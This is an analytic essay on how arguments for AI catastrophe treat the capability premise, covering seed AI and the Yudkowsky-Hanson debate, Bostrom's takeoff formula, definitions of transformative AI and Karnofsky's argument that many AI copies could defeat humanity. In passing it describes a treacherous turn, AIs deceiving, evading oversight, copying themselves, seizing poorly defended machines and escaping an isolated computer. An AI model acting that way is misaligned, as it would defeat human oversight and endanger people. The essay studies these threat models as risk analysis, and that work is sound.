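# How arguments about AI risk conceive the route to superintelligence in the deep learning era

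## The capability premise in arguments for AI catastrophe

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, differ a good deal in detail. Most of them share three steps:

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Some of those systems may have goals that conflict with what people want.
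3. Those systems could then take control from humanity, or people could hand it to them.

The subject here is Step 1, the capability premise that someone will build AI able to overpower or outcompete humanity. Research on the other two steps covers alignment (how to give an AI the aims its makers intend) and control (how to contain an AI that has the wrong aims). Both matter here only where an answer about capability changes them.

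Nearly all published versions of the argument open with the capability premise. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) reduces the case to two claims: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) starts from AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world, and only then turns to their goals. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI with the relevant abilities; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive-looking systems that sometimes do; (4) some deployed systems will seek power on a large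 scale; (5) this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith states each premise on the condition that the earlier ones hold, so the probability of catastrophe is a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The total can never exceed P(1), the probability of the capability premise. Raising P(1) from 50% to 100% doubles the total if the other factors stay the same. Carlsmith's total was about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% by May 2022. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites critics of this premise who doubt that anyone could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070.

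Capability alone is not enough for disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control: an AI is able to undermine human control, it has a tendency to do so, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also separates capabilities from propensities, but adds that whether safety measures suffice depends on how capable the system is.

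### Four questions inside the premise

The claim that developers will build very capable AI does not specify how capable the AI will be, by what route developers will reach that level, how fast they will do so, or what evidence would justify believing it.

The highest level in common use is superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and it is defined in different ways. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency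 of a well-educated adult, scored from 0 to 100% with tests adapted from human psychology. A system could do well on such tests and still be unable to do most jobs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions of this kind, arguing that human cognition is not very general, and favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

An argument for AI catastrophe can assume less than superintelligence. Carlsmith requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, and persuasion. The system must also make and carry out plans, and model the world accurately enough to represent what gaining power would achieve. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues instead define sufficient power by its outcome,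 so even relatively weak AIs would qualify if they drove humanity extinct over hundreds of years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the required level as a combination of particular abilities, including deception, long-term planning, evading oversight and copying itself to new machines, and notes that experts disagree about which combination would be enough.

Greater intelligence also does not always bring control. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent.

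Carlsmith thinks minds well above the human level are possible largely for physical reasons. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second, and optical signals about a million times faster. A supercomputer can fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. These figures make it plausible that such minds could exist, but they don't show how to build them.

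In arguments about AI risk, the usual route to superintelligence until the mid-2010s was a seed AI, an imagined program that rewrites its own code. Since then, the usual routes have been larger training runs with known methods, and AI that does the work of AI researchers. The route affects what could stop the process. Larger training runs need chips, electricity, data and money, and a shortage of any of them would slow progress. A program that became superintelligent by rewriting itself on one computer would run into few of those limits.

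Takeoff is the standard term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff, in which ability jumps, from one that is fast but continuous. People often confuse the two. In a continuous takeoff, systems of intermediate ability exist, though perhaps only briefly.

The evidence has changed along with the route. Proponents of seed AI had no such system to study, so they reasoned from general principles and analogies. Researchers can now study actual models and plot their training compute, test scores and performance on long tasks. But no ordinary benchmark measures the ability to overpower humanity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in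 the world.

### One program overnight, or many models year by year

Two different scenarios would both satisfy the capability premise, but they support different arguments. In the first, a program in a single laboratory starts improving itself one evening and by morning is far ahead of every other AI and every human institution. In the second, a dozen companies sell AI models that each get somewhat better every year, until the models together outdo people at most things that matter.

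Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) found that Bostrom's case for catastrophe relies on a sudden jump in AI capability at three points. First, an AI can gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world, only if it is far ahead of its nearest rival. Second, trial and error cannot solve the alignment problem if the first serious failure comes from a system already too strong to correct. Third, in a "treacherous turn", an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. A jump makes this more likely, because without one, people would presumably have caught weaker AIs trying it and failing.

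Each of these points is weaker if there are many models and they improve yearly. The danger is then that companies deploy AIs throughout the economy before anyone has solved alignment, and human values gradually cease to determine what happens. Adamczewski associates this scenario with the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. It depends on a gap between AIs and humans, whereas the overnight story needs a gap between one AI and the next best. One objection is that people would notice misaligned models early and fix them. A researcher commenting on Adamczewski's post found this unsatisfying, because a fault can be apparent without being easy to fix, and a model with that fault may still be useful. Carlsmith does not regard a sudden takeoff as essential to the core argument.

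Whether one dominant AI is more dangerous than many is unsettled. Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model in which p is the chance that a superintelligent AI is aligned with human values. If there is only one such AI, humanity survives with probability p. If there are many, a fraction p of them will be aligned, and if the AIs bargain peacefully, humanity's side ends up with about a fraction p of the world's resources. Anyone averse to risk should prefer a sure share to a gamble on everything, so having many AIs looks safer. Cappelen and colleagues add that this result could fail because the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity even with aligned ones around, or alignment might reduce capability somewhat, which would weaken the aligned AIs' bargaining position.

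### How a current model is made

Current AI fits the idea that superintelligence will arrive through many commercial models much better than the idea that it will arrive overnight, so most evidence about the capability premise concerns how companies train these models.

A model of this kind is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units arranged in layers, each passing numbers to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of what the model can do depends on these numbers, and programmers write the procedure that finds them rather than the numbers themselves.

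The first stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text and other data, mostly made by people. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error at that point, usually called the loss, is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11, and complete confidence in the right token gives zero. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and computing power, grew out of measurements of this stage.

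Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries various responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from human judgements about which answer is better. In mathematics and programming, it is often a verifiable reward, which a program can compute, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros, by 2025. Numbers this large are often compared in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁶ is two orders of magnitude more than 10²⁴. The report estimates that compute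 for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. That is a doubling time of roughly five months, or an order of magnitude about every 17 months. Five years at that rate would multiply training compute by 5⁵, or about 3,000.

Models also use compute while answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube", while a reasoning model checked several candidates against the clues and chose the coffee bean. The report also includes test results for a model called s1, whose scores in competition mathematics and PhD-level science rose when researchers gave it more computing time per question. What a model can do therefore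 depends partly on how much computing time it gets for each answer. It also depends on the software around the model. With memory, a web browser and other tools, a model becomes an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but its evidence predates December 2025 and so describes models at least a year old. In the 3 December 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter, *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. He also covered a call by the US government and eight technology companies for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and warned that AI will gain abilities, some of them dangerous, that people had not considered in advance. Anthropic's Claude now leads part of the company's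 research on new models under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubted that AI improving AI will set off runaway growth, while Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

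## Seed AI: the route through a program that rewrites itself

The idea of a self-improving program goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

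Good's conclusion does not follow "unquestionably", because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and the step after that might be harder. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the more intelligent system can design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats this as the central open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He did more than anyone to turn Good's idea into an argument about risk.

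Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He did not picture a program editing its own source code. He guessed that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would provide even a much smaller sum before seeing the machine work.

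### A program that edits its own code

In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky says he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. He explained the mechanism at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts that he and the economist Robin Hanson exchanged, mostly in late 2008.

In his example, an AI stores and retrieves its memories with some algorithm X, and a programmer asks it to write a better one. This looks like an ordinary programming task, except that the AI can install the new algorithm in itself and start its next task with a better memory. People have never been able to do this with their own brains. Farming, writing and science changed what people knew and how many of them could specialise, but the brain's circuitry stayed roughly as evolution had left it.

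Yudkowsky compared the difference to a bond. Someone who spends the interest every year receives the same amount each time, so total income y grows linearly, y = mt. If the interest is reinvested, the total grows in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives an exponential curve. He used the comparison to explain why past trends might be a poor guide once a system is improving itself, but he did not think an equation like this could predict a real AI.

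A program that edits itself may also soon stop improving. If an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) processes its own code, it gains speed once, and repeating the process brings no further gain. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, modified its own rules of thumb and found a few improvements, then stalled. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall like this or to "go FOOM", becoming far smarter than anything else within weeks or hours. Anything in between would need the returns from self-improvement to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

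In the 2013 paper he describes the dividing line with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, it would be the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, the total gain from one initial improvement is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

so k = 0.5 doubles the original gain and k = 0.9 multiplies it by ten, after which progress stops. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit.

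But k alone does not determine speed. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k but no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Speed depends as much on the length of each cycle as on the gain per cycle, which becomes important when the AI is a neural network.

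Yudkowsky's main evidence that k could exceed 1 came from human evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the stage before it. So the difficulty of increasing intelligence through blind selection doesn't seem to have risen steeply on the way to the human level. This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns a different search process, and it stops at the human level, where the argument most needs support. Yudkowsky's estimate of where an explosion would begin was very wide. His median guess was well above an improved compiler and significantly below an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel.

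### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the question of speed into one line:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so it is high when a lot of work yields little progress. The system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

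While people do all the design work and their effort stays constant, constant recalcitrance gives steady, straight-line progress. The behaviour changes once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. Suppose that from then on O equals I, and choose units so that intelligence starts at 1. The outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence rises:

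| Recalcitrance | Equation | Solution | Level at t = 0.9 | Level at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, R = 1 | dI/dt = I | I = eᵗ | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| Falling, R = 1/I | dI/dt = I² | I = 1/(1 − t) | 10 | none: infinite at t = 1 |
| Rising, R = I | dI/dt = 1 | I = 1 + t | 1.9 | 11 |
| Rising faster, R = I² | dI/dt = 1/I | I = √(1 + 2t) | 1.7 | 4.6 |

If recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, stays constant, the result is an exponential intelligence explosion. If recalcitrance falls, the equation has intelligence reaching infinity in finite time, which is physically impossible, so some other limit would take over in practice. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, the AI needs all its extra ability to keep improving at the same pace, so it can improve itself indefinitely without an explosion.

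Bostrom thought a slow takeoff, lasting decades or more, was unlikely. The formula can't establish this because it is close to a definition of recalcitrance, as the number by which optimization power must be divided to give the rate of improvement in intelligence. The formula is useful for showing what one would have to measure.

It also gives no sudden jump unless somebody adds one. Let people contribute a constant effort H and let the AI contribute an amount aI, proportional to its intelligence. Then

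dI/dt = (H + aI)/R

At the crossover aI equals H, so with R unchanged, progress is exactly twice as fast as it would be with people alone. The AI's contribution grows gradually up to that point. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* criticizes Bostrom's diagram of takeoff on the same grounds, because the diagram shows the pace changing abruptly when AI reaches the human baseline and again at the crossover. AI somewhat below human level should already speed up research somewhat. A jump would occur only if self-improvement were impossible below some threshold and powerful just above it.

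### What the picture assumes

The overnight version of the story needs more than a high k. It takes at least four things for granted:

- **Readable code.** The AI can look at its own workings, understand what each part does and see how to improve it.
- **Cheap edits.** A change takes effect almost at once and costs little, so the AI can make thousands of them.
- **One local project.** The important discoveries happen inside a single AI, and rivals can't copy them in time. In a passage of Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces, the typical scenario has one AI and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale, until they find a big innovation in software architecture.
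- **Little need for new hardware or experiments.** The AI gets most of its gains by thinking, on computers that already exist.

In Yudkowsky's account, hardware could speed the AI up but would not slow it down. An AI improving too slowly to matter might take over poorly defended machines on the internet, or rent others, and the extra computing power might push it past the threshold. He contrasted the five million years in which hominid brains grew fivefold with an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

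### Hanson's objection

Hanson mainly disputed that the explosion would be local. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe such a plan. Yet the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come fairly close to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this enormous head start in the most powerful technology of the century, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

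Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In a 2010 post he applied the same reasoning to minds. A city works well when a great many details are right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly worth more than all the others, and he thought minds were similar. He also pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat then moved on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

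Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never altered the brains of the people using them, so they never closed the loop of self-improvement. He also thought that improving one mind was quite different from adding more minds, since four chimpanzees do not make a human. He gave his best answer on sharing in 2013. He argued that China can grow faster than Australia because knowledge crosses borders and a poorer country can import it cheaply, while chimpanzees never caught up with early humans because useful genes did not cross between the species. So whether one AI gets far ahead of the others depends partly on whether other projects can use its improvements. Yudkowsky expected designs to remain too different for that, but he granted that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing ideas, and said this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

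Hanson has mostly been right about sharing in the deep learning era. Several companies train broadly similar networks, and ideas have passed readily between them through publications and staff. His sympathy for Cyc has held up less well. Current models depend on a huge amount of knowledge, as Lenat thought an AI must, but they get it from a general learning procedure rather than from people entering facts. This is closer to the view of Yudkowsky, who dismissed Cyc and argued that the algorithms were what mattered.

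### The same assumptions applied to a neural network

From about 2023, critics on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, argued that the idea of seed AI does not apply to deep learning. Their case is strongest against the first two assumptions.

A large model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, which nobody can read the way one reads a program. There is no line of code for memory, for example, that could be replaced with a better one. An ability may depend on a great many weights, each of which may also affect many other abilities. A model examining its own weights would face the same difficulty as its makers, at least until it was much better than they are at this kind of analysis, and by then it might already be dangerous for other reasons.

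Part of the system is readable, however, because programmers write the code that defines the network's layout, prepares the data and runs the training. A model that is good at programming can edit all of this code, but most such edits affect only its successor, after a new training run. For the largest models, that means weeks or months of pretraining.

How fast an AI improves itself depends partly on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose each round makes it 10% better by some measure. It then needs 25 rounds to become ten times better, because 1.1²⁵ is about 10.8. That takes about a day if a round takes an hour, but more than six years if a round takes three months. These figures are only illustrative, and a better training method might yield far more than 10%. But by lengthening each round, deep learning can turn an overnight explosion into a gradual one without changing k.

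Some changes are much quicker than a full training run. A model can write better instructions for itself, build software tools, find ways to run on less computing power, or help with a short round of further training. The critics accept that such gains are possible, but expect them to run out sooner than gains from deeper changes. That is plausible for savings such as faster arithmetic, which speed up the model's thinking without improving its quality. It is less obvious for tools, since a model with a good theorem checker or search program can solve problems it could not solve before.

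The third assumption is also hard to defend. A team in a basement can't pay for the largest training runs, and a company that can will usually have competitors, investors and suppliers who notice what it is doing. High costs keep the number of leading projects small, so one of them could still get well ahead, but it would not start with resources that are tiny on a global scale.

Researchers seldom know in advance which change to a network will help. They test a change, often on a small model first, and then have to check whether the gain persists in a large one. Thinking harder can reduce the number of experiments needed, and a very capable AI might choose them far better than people do, but it would still need chips to run them.

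Only Yudkowsky's point about spreading across hardware still holds up fairly well. A model is easy to copy, and anyone with enough chips can run many copies at once. But this produces more minds of the same quality, and Yudkowsky himself had argued that more minds are a poor substitute for a better one. Someone who relies on a million copies to drive the intelligence explosion is much closer to Hanson's picture of a large community of researchers.

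The critics also argue that people who expected a very fast takeoff because an AI would rewrite its own code should now be less confident in one if the AIs that companies build can't readily do that. Some of these people seem not to have changed their minds.

### Was the conclusion ever "expect seed AI"?

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered a version of this complaint in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They say MIRI talked so much about self-improvement because of what its opponents believed at the time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing at its old exponential rate even after AIs joined the research. Hanson thought the power lay in human culture and that no superintelligence would outstrip the rest of humanity. Many others thought AI could not get far beyond people at all. They write that the important conclusion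 against such views was always that a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly improve until it leaves humans far behind, rather than "expect seed AI".

They concede much about the route. They read seed AI as Yudkowsky's top guess before deep learning took off. In 2003 no method worked very well, so it was reasonable to think that progress required understanding intelligence, and that whoever understood it could write a small, clean program to take over the work. Instead, people found methods that produce capable systems without much understanding. MIRI was slow to see how far those methods might go. At a conference in January 2015, Soares put the chance that deep learning would lead all the way to AGI at between 10 and 40%.

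This defence does not quite fit the history. A reader replied beneath the post that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had intended to build a seed AI, so self-rewriting was more than an example for use against sceptics. Yudkowsky's later position is easier to defend. Nineteen years after coining the term, he said he would now talk about "capability gain", meaning how an AI's power grows with more resources and further optimization, with self-improvement as only one input.

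Still, Good's argument requires only that AI become good enough at designing AI to produce better successors. It doesn't depend on readable code, because training a new network counts as designing one. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described how automated services could improve AI without any single program rewriting itself, and AI companies now pursue a related loop in which models do more and more of the research. Unreadable weights make it harder for a program to rewrite itself, but they give no reason to think that AI's ability will stop at the human level.

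The defence loses most of the support for the word "rapidly". In the 2008 version, speed came from an AI making changes to itself that needed few resources, on hardware it already had. Secrecy and a decisive lead over rivals followed from that speed. Without this mechanism, an explosion might still be fast, but proponents have to show it from the length of training runs, the supply of chips and the rate at which better ideas become harder to find. Whether one project would end up far ahead of the rest is then a separate question.

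Soares and Bensinger cite AlphaZero as evidence that reality has been more extreme than Yudkowsky predicted. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself and far surpassed the best human players. This is good evidence that human skill is not an upper limit, and that a system can pass it quickly without editing its own code. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and simulating a game takes very little computation. AI research has none of these advantages to the same degree, so AlphaZero is weak evidence of how fast a general AI would improve.

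Their remaining claim is that AI may become dangerous before it does much self-improvement, because human researchers might "fumble their way" to a system that can already overpower people. If so, the capability premise doesn't need an intelligence explosion. It then depends on how far people can push current methods themselves. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano later disagreed about this at length, and the older texts, written about a quite different kind of program, do little to settle it.

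## Transformative AI as a replacement for superintelligence

An AI could change the world without rewriting its own code or being better than people at everything. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds work on AI risk, adopted the term "transformative AI", which is broad enough to cover such an AI. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

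Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. An AI is transformative if at least one of these holds:

1. It can do everything that human scientists would have to do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
2. It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and for about what it costs to employ people.
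3. It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one, but neither strictly implies the other. The first two conditions of the detailed definition concern what an AI can do, whereas the short definition concerns what actually happens.

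He compared transformative AI with Bostrom's superintelligence, AGI and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The definition of AGI he quoted was AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. HLMI is a term from expert surveys for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. All three require ability across many kinds of work, whereas a transformative AI could be far better than people at a few important things and very bad at the rest.

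### How large a change

Many readers took the definition to mean a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended, perhaps because business writers were already announcing a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) plots six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

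Muehlhauser added in a footnote that he did not necessarily expect a change of this size to be complete within a few decades. AI developments in that time might only make the change inevitable, much as the industrial revolution's effects may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, before most of them had occurred.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the term a number in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview. Her test is whether AI makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. If T is the doubling time in years, then

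yearly growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

which is about 2.8% for T = 25 and 32% for T = 2.5.

### The virtual professional and PASTA

Cotra also had to imagine a particular system, because no one can estimate training costs from an effect alone. She chose a "virtual professional", or in the interview a "virtual human", which can do what a remote worker can do, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. She thought this would be slightly more than was needed to transform the economy, since a model with some gaps might also do it if it were superhuman in other areas. She then forecast when the computing power to train a virtual professional would become affordable.

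In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2021) described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of AIs, with some writing papers, others checking them for errors and others managing the work. Karnofsky wanted to avoid arguments about AGI because he thought the case for a historic change did not need them.

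He singled out research because new ideas depend on how many minds are looking for them, and the human population grows slowly. If AIs could do all of the research, their ideas would lead to more and better AIs, which would have more ideas. AI that only helps human researchers does not complete this feedback loop.

The definition doesn't specify how much faster science would go. As a rough model, suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is ten for f = 90% and a hundred for f = 99%, so most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent. But getting from 90% to 99% could take many years, and experiments may take time whether people or AI run them. Critics have pointed out that scientists have already handed most of their calculation to machines without causing a growth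 explosion. Karnofsky granted that a dramatic acceleration was not self-evident and that he had not tightly proved it.

### Four hard cases

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels of change that AI could bring, all of them practically irreversible. Narrowly transformative AI remakes one domain, as nuclear weapons did with war. Transformative AI affects most important parts of life, as electricity did; most people would now struggle to survive without it. Radically transformative AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky meant only this last level by "transformative AI", so an AI with effects like electricity's would fall short of his standard.

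Even Karnofsky's standard is hard to apply. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so by total growth alone, the computer age has already surpassed the industrial revolution. The best answer is that the industrial revolution changed the rate of growth and began an expansion that has continued since. Cotra's test captures this better than Karnofsky's wording.

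A narrow AI system that transforms biology might end most diseases but be unable to do unrelated tasks, such as writing a business letter. It would not be AGI, HLMI or a superintelligence, but it could meet the short definition of transformative AI. It would also meet the first detailed condition if it could do all of the research by itself. If it only proposed molecules for thousands of people to test, it would fail that condition, even if it had the same effect on the world. Someone might use it to make a weapon, but a system that can't plan outside biology would struggle to take control of anything.

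**A superintelligence nobody uses**, such as one running on an isolated computer, fails the short definition because it has changed nothing. It passes the first two detailed conditions, which concern only ability. Cotra's report handles this case by assuming that people use the software everywhere. This is the most awkward of the four cases for an argument about risk, because a system that escaped from the computer could go from having no effect to having a fatal one, and a label that depends on effects would then apply too late to be useful.

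The models of late 2026 have over a billion users and have proved major theorems, but the world economy is growing at nowhere near 32% a year. They also cannot do most of the jobs of 2016, many of which are physical. They are therefore not transformative by Cotra's test or by Karnofsky's second condition, although one can reasonably argue that they are comparable to electricity. Muehlhauser's remark about 1810 makes this verdict provisional, because growth figures from that year would have shown little of what was coming.

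### What the substitution gained and lost

The most obvious advantage of replacing superintelligence with transformative AI is that the threshold is lower. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many paths to it, some of which would not require AI to reproduce most of what a brain does. Lowering the threshold raises the first of the six probabilities that Carlsmith multiplies to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but the later ones then apply to weaker systems and may fall, so the overall estimate need not rise.

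The term also avoids some fruitless arguments. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy wanted to discuss AI's impact without first settling whether the AI would be a single program or spread through the economy, or whether a machine can love. She acknowledged that this made the term less concrete, and said that she and her colleagues used more specific pictures when they thought about strategy.

Economists can at least say what a tenfold rise in growth would mean and apply their growth models to it, but they are far from agreeing on how much AI will raise growth. In an October 2025 interview with Cotra on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, the host Rob Wiblin said informed opinion ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to a peak above 1,000% a year. Cotra thought the two sides were relying on different stretches of history. Those who expect little change look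 at the last 100 to 150 years, when the richest economies grew at about 2% a year and neither electricity nor the computer produced a visible jump. Those who expect a lot look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to 2% now, so they don't see 2% as a natural limit.

The loss is more serious for the argument about catastrophe, because the size of AI's effect doesn't determine whether it is dangerous. An economy could grow ten times faster with AIs that always did what people wanted. People could also slowly lose control in an economy growing at 1% a year, which would be only about four and a half times larger after 150 years. "Superintelligence" came closer to implying danger, since an intellect far better than people at strategy, persuasion and engineering could plausibly defeat them. An argument from transformative AI to catastrophe needs the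 further premise that such AI could overpower humanity.

Because the term is loose, different authors who forecast "transformative AI" are often forecasting different things. An expert survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), set the threshold at AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) required AI that can be trained quickly and cheaply to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, a much higher threshold chosen with existential threats in mind. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast earlier, partly because she had come to think a less capable system would be enough.

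### Defeat by numbers

Karnofsky supplied the missing premise in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, published on his blog, Cold Takes. He asked whether AIs could defeat humanity if they tried, leaving aside why they would want to. He argued that AIs with roughly human abilities might manage it by outnumbering people, whereas earlier writers had relied on superhuman abilities, such as inventing weapons nobody could anticipate.

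The argument depends on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Once training is over, the same computers can run many copies:

copies running for a year = training compute / (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his figures from Cotra's framework, for a model arriving around 2036 that could do more or less any intellectual task a remote worker can. He assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train it and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run it. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

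10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million

This number of copies is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces including reserves, and around 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky thought there could soon be billions of them.

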